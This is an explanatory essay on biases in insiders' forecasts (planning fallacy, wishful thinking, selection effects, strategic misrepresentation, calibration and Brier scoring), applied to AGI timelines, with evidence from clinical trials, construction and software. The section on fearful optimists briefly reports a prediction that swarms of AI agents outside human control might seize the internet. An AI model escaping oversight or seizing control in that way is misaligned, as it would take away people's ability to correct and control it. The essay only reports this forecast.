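# Forecasts by insiders: optimism about one's own field, and what it means for predictions about AI

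## Settling what an insider's forecast claims

An insider's forecast is a prediction by someone who works on the thing predicted, such as a contractor's completion date for a bridge, a drug company's estimate that a trial will succeed, or a computer scientist's guess at when machines will match people. Governments, investors and newspapers ask insiders because they know things that outsiders do not. Insiders also make fairly regular errors, which researchers have measured in clinical trials, construction, business and surveys about technology. Insiders often expect more progress than occurs, or expect it sooner. In artificial intelligence, their forecasts have been too early on some questions and too late on others.

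Before correcting such a forecast, a reader has to know what it is a forecast of, which takes work in AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people predicting different things under one name. They add that plenty of disagreement remains even when everyone agrees on the terms, so clearer definitions will show what people disagree about but will not settle the argument.

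### Projects, fields and the world

An insider's forecast may be about their own project, their field's progress, or the field's effects on the world. An engineer at an AI company might predict that her team's model will be ready in March, that AI systems will handle a week of programming unaided by 2028, and that half of today's programming jobs will be gone by 2035. She knows the model in detail and partly controls when it ships. Progress across the field depends on rivals, funders and unsolved problems. The number of jobs lost depends on customers, managers, courts and unions, about which she may know no more than any well-read outsider, so a good record on ship dates is weak evidence that she is right about jobs.

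Claims about technology also divide into capability forecasts, about what a system can do in a test, and adoption forecasts, about how widely people use it and with what effect. Sarma and colleagues split the path into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms build it into widely used products. It measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security only later. The gaps between stages vary widely. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after manufacturers began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the whole range of human intellectual ability) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

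### A date, a measure and a judge

A forecast that something will happen "soon" has no date, so no outcome can count against it. Naming a year is far better but still leaves the claim ambiguous. Inc. Russia reported that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. "By 2028" could mean by the first day of that year or by the last, and the later reading allows nearly twice as much time. The forecast also depends on what counts as AGI.

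There is no agreement on what counts as AGI or whether it has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. When Huang had made the claim before, he used a modest definition of AGI as an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman's figure at the time was "70 to 80% there", which is an estimate of progress rather than a probability, and leaves unstated how much progress is needed in total. Others think that AGI arrived much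 earlier. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, cites a 2023 essay in which two computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, held that the language models of that year already qualified.

OpenAI and Microsoft had more reason than most to define AGI precisely, because from 2019 a contract worth billions gave Microsoft commercial rights only to technology from before AGI. Willison (2026) traces how the terms changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Press reports in December 2024 described a later financial test, under which AGI would mean systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025, Microsoft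 (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later, the companies stopped tying payments to AGI. Under the new terms, in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

Even when a forecast names a good measure, someone may still have to judge whether it came true. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) break general intelligence into ten abilities and score each with tests adapted from human psychology. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but they concede that some of the tests are loose enough for different people to arrive at different scores. Results can be disputed even on a benchmark with exact marking. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments,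 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. A prediction of "95% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on which software was used, which the prediction didn't specify.

Take, then, the sentence "AI will soon write most code". "Write" might include a suggestion that a programmer accepts and then changes. "Code" might mean lines typed, lines that enter a finished product, or lines still running a year later. "Most" could refer to one company or to the world. Here is an invented version that someone could score:

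> There is a 70% chance that AI systems will generate more than half of the lines added in December 2028 to the 500 most-used public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A named university group will sample 2,000 changes, apply a labelling rule published today, and announce the result by 31 March 2029. The share this month, measured the same way, is 30%.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for writing forecasting questions. One is to state the current value, since "more than half" predicts a large rise from 30% but a small one from 49%. Another is to make sure that a source will exist to settle the question when it comes due. A question that depends on "a report by Gartner, McKinsey or similar" fails, because there may be no such report.

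Making the claim this precise also narrows it. The invented forecast leaves out all private code, which may be what an employer cares about. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where the organisers have to choose concrete criteria for AGI. These narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the platforms' dates probably come out earlier. A reader who rewrites an insider's vague sentence should check that the insider would accept the new one, or else score more than one reading of the original.

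Finally, the forecast needs a probability. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). If 18 months pass without it, he will not have been wrong, because "could" is compatible with both a 2% and a 90% chance.

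### Leaning one way, and being too sure

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to predict more, faster or cheaper progress than occurs. The errors must tend in the same direction over many forecasts, so one late bridge is not enough to show it. Overprecision is a different fault, in which the forecaster is too sure and outcomes fall outside the stated range too often, on either side.

Two hypothetical engineers illustrate the difference between optimism bias and overprecision. Each forecasts the dates of ten product launches, with ranges meant to contain the true date nine times in ten. Anna's launches all come three months late, but her ranges extend five months either side of her forecasts, so they contain every launch. She is optimistic but not overprecise. Half of Ben's launches come four months early and half come four months late. His average error is zero, but his ranges extend only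 one month either side and miss all ten launches. Adding three months to Anna's dates would correct them. The same change would make Ben's dates too late on average; he needs ranges at least four times as wide.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had used "overconfidence" for both faults and for a third, an inflated view of how one compares with other people. In the experiments they reviewed, people overestimated how well they did on hard tasks and underestimated it on easy ones. People even allowed too much time for jobs that turned out to be short. Overprecision was much more consistent. Ranges that people offered with 90% confidence held the true answer less than half of the time, and asking in other ways reduced the problem but never reversed it. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, add that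 people realise they lack knowledge but do not know how to build that into their probabilities. Much of this evidence comes from quiz questions such as the length of the Nile, so the exact figures may not carry over to technology dates. The pattern still suggests widening an insider's range by default and shifting its centre only on evidence about that kind of forecast.

It is hard to tell optimism bias from overprecision using a single yes-or-no prediction. If an insider gives 90% to an event that does not happen, she may be biased towards expecting progress, or she may be too sure of all her predictions. Her other forecasts can show which explanation is right. If she has an optimism bias, she will mostly be surprised by things that fail to arrive, whereas if she is only overprecise, things she had dismissed will surprise her about as often.

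### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone takes little skill. If half of all launches in an industry are on time, a forecaster who gives every launch a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which launches are more likely to be late.

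The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell cases apart in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not | How often such events must happen to beat "50%" |
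|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | more than 65% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | more than 72.5% |

Suppose that an insider gives 80% to each of ten milestones. If eight happen, her squared error is 0.04 on each of those eight and 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. If only five happen, her average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% each time. Squared errors don't show whether her forecasts were too high or too low, so it helps to also compare her average forecast with the share of milestones that happened. In the second case, she forecast 80% and only 50% happened, so she overestimated progress by 30 percentage points.

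A forecaster can't improve her expected score by misstating the probability. If an event has a true probability *p* and she says *q*, her expected score, where lower is better, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which doesn't depend on *q*. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. In the bad case above, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, so the terms are 0.25 and 0.09, which add up to the 0.34.

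One outcome is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. If Legg's date passes without AGI, his 65% forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.42, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 65% predictions fail about one time in three. Judging him takes many settled forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

### The inside view and the outside view

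A forecaster who takes the inside view estimates a probability from the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the foreseeable obstacles. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Those cases are called the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is its base rate. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people make overly optimistic forecasts because they treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

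The standard illustration is an anecdote from the same paper. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year, he asked everyone on the team to write on a slip of paper how many months a complete draft would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked a member who knew about other curriculum teams how they had fared. The member said that some had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, and the work took eight years.

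The outside view is harder to apply to AGI because AGI has no past cases. One forecaster might choose earlier predictions by AI researchers as the reference class, another the spread of electricity, and a third the last five years of progress in AI, and they would get different answers. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" have also drifted in meaning. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* lists several current senses and describes a 2021 proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to drop the terms. They are still useful when the person invoking the outside view names the reference class and gives the base rate.

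### Optimists who are afraid

In ordinary speech an optimist expects what she hopes for, but AI insiders' expectations often differ from their hopes. Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a commentary from September 2026, describes a week in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the race to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there and stayed, put the odds of human extinction within the decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's head, said that in a year, or perhaps as little as six months, swarms of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet. People who make forecasts like these expect very fast progress and dread it.

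If such dates turn out too early, they will count as optimism bias, because the term describes the direction of the error, not the forecaster's mood. Wishful thinking would be a poor explanation for them. It fits better when a forecaster welcomes the result and has money in it, as with Elon Musk, who according to NDTV responded to an AI-assisted mathematical proof in November 2026 by announcing that superintelligence had arrived. But forecasters who fear the result can also be biased, because a frightening early date can bring attention, funding and a sense of mattering, which can skew a forecast as much as hope does.

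## Finding what could have biased it

Hope and fear are not the only things that can bias an insider's forecast, and the right correction depends on which causes are present. If an engineer has honestly underestimated her own workload, we can use the records of her earlier projects to work out how much time to add. If only believers join her field, surveying more of her colleagues will produce the same answer. If she gives investors one date and her family another, we need the one she gives her family. These causes produce somewhat different evidence, but most real forecasts come with too little data to tell them apart clearly.

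### Planning one's own work

The planning fallacy is underestimating the time or cost of one's own task while knowing that similar tasks ran over. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the American military that preceded their better-known 1979 paper of the same title, traced it to the inside view, in which a planner thinks through the steps of the job. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent setbacks each have a 7% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

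People don't do this sum intuitively, and adding extra time for delays is rarely enough, because planners start from the original date and stay close to it. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that people are more likely to treat a case as unique when they know it in detail or care about it intensely. If so, insiders are more at risk of doing this than most people.

The best-known measurements come from students. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their final-year theses. Four had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the 37 met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had given for the case in which everything went as poorly as it could. The predictions were still informative,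 because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had other students say aloud whatever came to mind while they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, while only 3% were about problems that might come up and 7% about past experience. The students remembered being late before, but they blamed temporary causes specific to that occasion, and did so more than when they explained a friend's lateness. A student who blames a broken laptop for last year's delay, for example, sees no reason to expect a delay this year.

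Another experiment tested whether thinking about the past would improve predictions. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. A separate group, the observers, predicted when the students who hadn't been prompted to think about the past would finish.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction |
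|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who first recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who also worked out how that history could repeat itself | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Recalling earlier assignments made little difference by itself. Students who had to connect those assignments to the new one were no longer biased on average, but their forecasts were just as far off, because some of them now allowed too much time. A correction for optimism can therefore remove the average bias from a set of forecasts without making it any clearer which projects will be late. The observers mentioned past experience far more often than the students did and tended to predict dates that were too late, so an outsider's forecast is not automatically better.

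The students seem to have believed their own predictions. In a study of coursework and household jobs, they were 74% sure on average of finishing their coursework on time, and 37% of them did. Half the participants knew the researchers would compare their predictions with the outcomes, and they were just as optimistic as the rest.

To check for the planning fallacy, a reader can compare a forecaster's dates for her own tasks with her dates for similar tasks that other people are doing. If the fallacy is present, the dates for her own tasks should be too early by a wider margin. It could easily affect an AI engineer's forecast of when her own model will be released. It is less likely to affect her forecasts for the whole field or for programming jobs, since she isn't planning that work. But if her forecast for the field depends on many steps all going well, small setbacks can still add up.

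### Wanting it to happen

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, occurs when wanting an outcome makes a person think it more likely. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) reviewed the research and found only 30 studies that tested this directly by varying what people wanted, though most people take the bias's existence for granted.

In the most common experiment, participants learn what share of the cards in a deck are marked, and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They then predict whether the next card will be marked. They say yes more often when a marked card would win them money, especially when half of the cards are marked. Rewards for accuracy don't usually reduce the effect, but it usually disappears if the experimenter asks for a probability instead of a yes or no. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that people who have to guess choose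 the outcome they hope for. In their own quiz experiments, wishes affected predictions only when the two possible answers seemed equally plausible.

This gives some reason to ask insiders for probabilities, and to suspect wishful thinking most where the evidence is thin. But cards and quizzes are very different from a scientist's life's work. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on less artificial events, such as competitions and stock prices, and the results varied considerably.

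*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) came closer to real forecasting by analysing six Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Participants rated developments they wanted as more probable than ones they felt neutral about, and developments they did not want as less probable. The gap narrowed over the rounds but did not always close.

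Nobody assigned the experts their wishes, though, so something other than those wishes could have produced the pattern. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) gives the example of the 1932 US presidential election, when 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's expected Hoover to win. Some voters may have liked a candidate for qualities that also made him likely to win, and others may have started to support him because he looked like the winner. An energy researcher might likewise favour solar power because she knows how cheap it has become, which is also a good reason to expect its use to grow.

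Bias is also harder to identify when forecasters can affect the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to rate her chances more highly. The same goes for the head of a laboratory who can move staff onto the model he most wants to release.

When forecasters have no such control, wishful thinking should push their forecasts toward what they want. Among researchers with similar knowledge, those who dread superintelligence should therefore give later dates than those who long for it. However, less is known about how dread affects forecasts than about how hope does. In the University of Amsterdam's *Making the future too bright* (2024), the neuroeconomist Jan Engelmann points out that earlier studies mainly looked at pleasant outcomes, such as winning a lottery.

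### Joining because one believes

A group's forecasts can be biased even if every member reasons well. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, makes this argument about AI. People's guesses about when human-level AI will arrive depend partly on what they know and partly on other things, such as temperament and how they read the history of technology. Those who expect it soon are more likely to make a career in AI, so people in the field will give earlier dates, on average, than a random group of people who knew just as much. The same selection can happen within the field when the researchers most hopeful about AGI choose to work on it directly.

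A toy model with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that everyone is equally well informed, and that their dates for human-level AI form a bell curve with an average of 2060 and a standard deviation of 20 years. The third with the earliest dates, which means everyone who expects it before about the middle of 2051, joins the field. In any bell curve, the lowest third averages 1.09 standard deviations below the middle, so the members average

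2060 − 1.09 × 20 ≈ 2038.

The members' forecasts are 22 years earlier than those of the population they came from, though nobody has made a mistake. Their dates also vary less than the population's, with a standard deviation of only about 11 years, and this agreement could easily be mistaken for expert consensus. Surveying a thousand members instead of fifty would give 2038 more precisely, but it wouldn't correct the bias.

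The people who stayed out average about 2071, so the two groups are 33 years apart. Correcting the insiders' forecasts by all 33 years would be too much, because 11 of those years come from the outsiders' average being later than that of the population as a whole. AI Impacts argues that in real groups, too, most of the bias should lie in the smaller, selected group.

Sorting in real life is much less strict. People also join a field for the salary, or because a good teacher worked in it. Suppose that people's dates have a correlation of only 0.3 with their eagerness to join, and that the most eager third join. The members' dates then average about 2053, less than seven years earlier than the average for everyone. The model also doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. If it arrives in 2038, then on average the members in the strict case were right and everyone else's dates were too late.

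AI Impacts found that researchers working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, by about two decades, but conceded that the AGI researchers might simply know more. One way to find out would be to ask students for their dates before they choose a career, and again ten years later. If selection is the cause, future AI researchers will already give earlier dates than their classmates in the first survey, whereas if knowledge is the cause, the gap will open after they join the field. Selection also matters less when a forecast comes from an explicit method that others can check, because the forecaster's temperament then affects the answer less.

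### Having something to gain

A forecaster may also give a forecast she doesn't believe. The planning scholars Martin Wachs and Bent Flyvbjerg have argued that this happens often in public works, and Flyvbjerg calls it strategic misrepresentation.

Suppose a ministry will fund the cheaper of two railway lines. Both planning teams privately expect a cost of £1 billion, but one writes down £700 million and wins. By the time the real cost emerges, half the track has been laid and the ministry would rather pay the difference than stop. The honest team has lost its project and learned to give a lower figure next time. A team can reach a low estimate without inventing a figure outright. If the estimate is the product of five assumptions, lowering each by 7% lowers the total by about 30%.

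Deliberate misrepresentation and the planning fallacy both produce projects that cost more than forecast, but other evidence can distinguish them. A second, higher estimate in the team's private files would point to misrepresentation. So would estimates that bunch just below the approval limit or jump as soon as funding is secure. Another test is to make the team pay for overruns, because a team that is deliberately underestimating costs should then stop.

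Overruns alone don't show that anyone lied. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for it, and the thesis students had no contract to win. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the people behind large government projects may deliberately give low figures to win approval. Their experiments show that honest people can make errors this large, but not how many of the people bidding for railways are honest.

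Researchers can gain money and attention by predicting an early date. A start-up that promises a breakthrough in three years will find investors more easily than one that promises it in thirty. But forecasters can also have motives to play progress down. A company facing new regulation may prefer to describe its product as an ordinary tool, and a manager whose bonus depends on meeting her own deadline has a reason to set a late one. The same company could have both motives, and tell investors that its software will soon replace whole departments while telling legislators that it merely helps staff with their work. Comparing what a forecaster tells different audiences in the same month takes little effort and can help reveal these motives.

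### Getting quoted

Even if a field has no bias, the forecasts that reach the public may not represent the field's views. Someone who expects AGI in three years has good reason to write a book about it, and a newspaper has good reason to interview her, while someone who expects it in 2110 may never mention the subject.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Ten of them expect AGI within five years and give ten interviews each, and the other 90 give one interview each. Of the 190 interviews, 100 are with people who hold the minority view. A reader of the press would think that about half of the field expects AGI within five years, when only a tenth does. Press coverage can also skew a single forecast, if a researcher says "between 2028 and 2045" and the headline reads "as soon as 2028".

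AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) put this effect at less than a decade for public statements about human-level AI, compared with around two decades for selection into the field. Both figures are rough judgments. In one collection of predictions, AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000 and other AI researchers made 16, although AGI researchers were a much smaller group at the time.

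Researchers can correct for this by surveying people from a list drawn up in advance, such as everyone who published at one conference, and checking whether those who reply differ from those who don't. If the same people give later dates in the survey than in the press, the press accounts for the difference.

AI Impacts considered two other popular explanations. One is that people predict great inventions will arrive shortly before their own deaths, so that they will live to see them. AI Impacts concluded that this probably has no substantial effect on forecasts of human-level AI. The other is that people always predict AI is 20 or 30 years away. AI Impacts found weak evidence that predictions cluster at around 20 years, but little evidence that a bias is the reason.

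### Errors in the other direction

Insiders' forecasts can also be much too late. In 1908, the aviation pioneer Wilbur Wright told an audience in Paris that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, in a speech accepting a medal, and he may have polished it. Still, the case is unusually clear because the forecast included a number and nobody disputes the outcome.

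Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI safety, uses the story in *Overconfident Pessimism*. He thinks Wright was so close to the difficulties that he took his own failure to see a solution as evidence that one was far off. In the planning fallacy, by contrast, close involvement makes people too hopeful. The difference may be whether the forecaster has a plan. The thesis students could picture each step to the end, so they pictured it going well, while Wright in 1901 knew the obstacles but didn't know how to overcome them. If that is right, an insider will tend to predict dates that are too early for work she knows how to do and too late for work that needs a new idea. To test this, one could sort her old forecasts into those two kinds before checking how they turned out.

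Fast growth can also make insiders' forecasts too late, if they extend it as a straight line. Suppose an AI system could do four-hour tasks last year and can do eight-hour tasks now. A forecaster who adds four hours every year will put 100-hour tasks 23 years away. If the length doubles every year instead, they are less than four years away. She will have to keep moving her dates earlier, and her errors will be larger the further ahead she forecasts. But task length can also level off after doubling for years, and then the straight line may turn out to be closer.

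Reputation can also bias a forecast. Muehlhauser describes talking to scientists who agreed with him that technology is very hard to predict, and then said confidently that a particular invention was more than 50 years away. These claims conflict, because anyone who is 90% sure that an invention is over 50 years off gives it at most a 10% chance of arriving sooner, and she needs to know quite a lot to say that. A forecaster who knows little should widen her range to include both earlier and later dates.

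A commenter on the essay suggests that the scientists were trying not to look like "a mere enthusiast". A scientist who promises fusion power in ten years and is wrong seems gullible, whereas hardly anyone will tease her for saying 50 if it takes 15. This is a conjecture without data, but it could be tested, because scientists protecting their reputations should give earlier dates in anonymous surveys than under their own names. Krizan and Windschitl list reasons for caution that are more private, such as lowering one's hopes to soften a disappointment or not wanting to tempt fate.

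Muehlhauser later withdrew part of his charge, acknowledging that he couldn't know the scientists were overconfident without seeing how their other predictions had turned out. Another commenter asked how he could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. Lists of famous wrong predictions leave those out, such as doubts in 1960 that families would soon commute by flying car. Some confident pessimism is also well founded. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion machines, and engineers know enough about engines to say that travel near the speed of light is a long way off.

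The most quoted case of a pessimistic expert is ambiguous. In a speech in Leicester in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", in the words that Today in Science History credits to *The Times*. Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. But *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, explains that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. He was right that trying to get power that way was hopeless. His reported words are broad enough to cover every other method too, but they contain no date or probability, so it is hard to say how wrong he was.

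### Reasoning from a motive to an error

Rutherford also had a possible motive for playing atomic power down. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. But the poor yield of the accelerator is enough to explain why he called atomic power moonshine, and *Atomic Anatomy* does not report that he said it to put others off.

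Motives are easy to find after the fact. An AI researcher who gives an early date may want funding, and one who gives a late date may want to keep regulators away. Since we could find a motive for either date, finding one doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Krizan and Windschitl similarly point out that people can be too optimistic because they are badly informed or misunderstand chance, so even a proven error doesn't show that desire caused it.

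What an interest does is make a claim less informative. Suppose that a reader gives a 30% chance to some milestone arriving by 2028, and then hears an expert predict that it will. Assume that the expert has some private knowledge and that these are the chances of her making the prediction:

| Expert | If the milestone is really coming | If it is not | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 63% |
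| With shares in the company | 95% | 85% | 32% |

The new probability comes from Bayes' rule. For the shareholder it is 0.3 × 0.95 divided by (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85), or about 32%. She is almost as likely to make the prediction when it is false as when it is true, so hearing it raises the reader's probability only slightly from the 30% he started with. His probability would fall below 30% only if she were more likely to make the prediction when it was false, as might happen if companies in trouble make the boldest promises.

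The reader should therefore set the shareholder's word aside and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as test results that someone else can repeat. He should also pay attention if she says the milestone is not coming. On the same assumptions, she would say so 5% of the time if it were coming and 15% of the time if it were not, so hearing it should lower his estimate from 30% to 12.5%.

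## Checking the record of people forecasting their own projects

The accuracy of earlier forecasts is another kind of evidence that doesn't depend on the forecaster's word. The best records come from researchers who collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so nobody could leave out the embarrassing ones.

### Clinical trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) compiled such a record for medicine in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. Between 2013 and 2017 they emailed the principal investigators (the scientists in charge) of 4,443 newly registered clinical trials, and 740 replied with forecasts for their own trials. Each estimated the probability that the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit as many patients as planned, and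 that it would close by the date first entered in the public register. By June 2019 some of the outcomes were known.

| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main measure | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

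The investigators were too optimistic on all three questions, most of all about timing. Of the trials they thought more likely than not to close on time, only 14% did.

The investigators did no better on the main result than someone who always says 50%, and much worse on the other two questions. Benjamin and colleagues also compared them with a forecaster who always gives the base rate. From more than 7,000 trials in the same register, Benjamin and colleagues took base rates of 54.0% for full recruitment and 27.3% for closing on time. For a positive result they used 48.3%, which they approximated from the rates at which new drugs pass each phase of testing. A forecaster who always gave these figures would have scored about 0.25 on the main result, 0.26 on recruitment and 0.14 on timing.

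The investigators did know something about their own trials, though. In random pairs of one trial with a positive result and one without, the investigator of the positive trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for recruitment was 64%. For timing it was 55%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

We can estimate how much this knowledge helped by supposing that every investigator had given the group's average forecast instead of their own. A forecast of 59.6% for every trial would have had an expected Brier score of 0.27 on the main result. The investigators' real forecasts scored 0.25, so the differences between them helped a little. On timing, a forecast of 72.2% for every trial would have scored 0.46, and the real forecasts scored 0.52. The differences between investigators on timing were mostly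 noise and made the forecasts worse. An investigator's view of whether her treatment works therefore deserves some weight, but her predicted closing date adds very little to the base rate.

A trial that closed a day late counted as late, and one that recruited 99 of its planned 100 patients counted as a failure, so the figures don't measure how far trials missed their targets. The 13.4% rate for closing on time is lower than the 27.3% rate partly because it includes trials that were still open after their planned closing date, while the 27.3% rate covers only trials that had closed.

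Only 16.7% of the investigators replied. Their publication records were similar to those of a random sample of investigators who did not reply, but they may have been more or less hopeful. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials which report their results early are more likely to have gone well. If so, the 104 trials with known results make investigators look more realistic than they are. Nobody paid the investigators for accuracy, and some may have felt that they ought to sound confident about their own trial, so the forecasts they emailed may be rosier than what they believed.

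It also doesn't show that insiders are worse at forecasting than other experts, because no outsiders forecast the same trials. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurologists, which did not find that people working on a trial were more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts.

Some of the forecasts were clearly too high, even without checking the results. About one investigator in five put the chance of a positive result at 90% or more. But a trial with 80% power, a common choice, will detect an effect of the expected size only 80% of the time. Even an investigator who is certain that the treatment works exactly as well as expected should therefore put the chance of a positive result in such a trial at 80%.

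### Railways, bridges and roads

Construction has a longer and more disputed record. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. Their 2002 paper, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates governments had when they decided to build. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost 45% more than estimated on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated.

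The sample was not random, since the three could only use projects for which they could find both figures. They thought this made the overruns look smaller, because well-run projects are more likely to keep good accounts. In a 2018 critique, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected to measuring overruns from the decision to build. Years can pass before work begins, and the project may change in that time, as when a railway gains two stations. Overruns are smaller when measured from the signed contract. Flyvbjerg answers that the early estimate is the one that persuaded the government to build. The larger overruns are more useful for judging a minister's first announcement, and the smaller ones for judging a contractor's bid.

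Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also argued that planners were mostly lying. They reasoned that honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink with practice, whereas the planners' errors fell on one side and had not shrunk in 70 years. But the planning fallacy could produce the same pattern.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that overruns can appear even when estimates have no bias. Suppose that two railway lines will each cost £1 billion, and that two honest teams estimate £800 million and £1.2 billion. The errors cancel out, but the government builds the line that looks cheaper, and it runs 25% over. The other line never enters the record because nobody builds it. On this account, the recorded overruns come from proposals that were chosen because they looked cheaper than their rivals, and would be too large a correction for an estimate that was not selected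 in this way.

### Software

Software projects also overrun their cost estimates, by about 30% on average according to a 2003 review cited in Jørgensen and Faugli's *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*.

Forecasts seem to be more accurate for small tasks. *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, by Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke, describes an experiment in which 20 professional programmers each estimated and then completed five tasks, which took between 30 and 60 hours in all. The median estimate was 14% below the actual time, so a task estimated at 10 hours would typically take about 11.6.

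The programmers were much worse at judging their own accuracy. Most of them thought the actual time was at least 60% likely to fall within 10% of their estimate, but it did only 15% of the time. Adding 16% to every estimate would remove most of the optimism but leave the ranges far too narrow.

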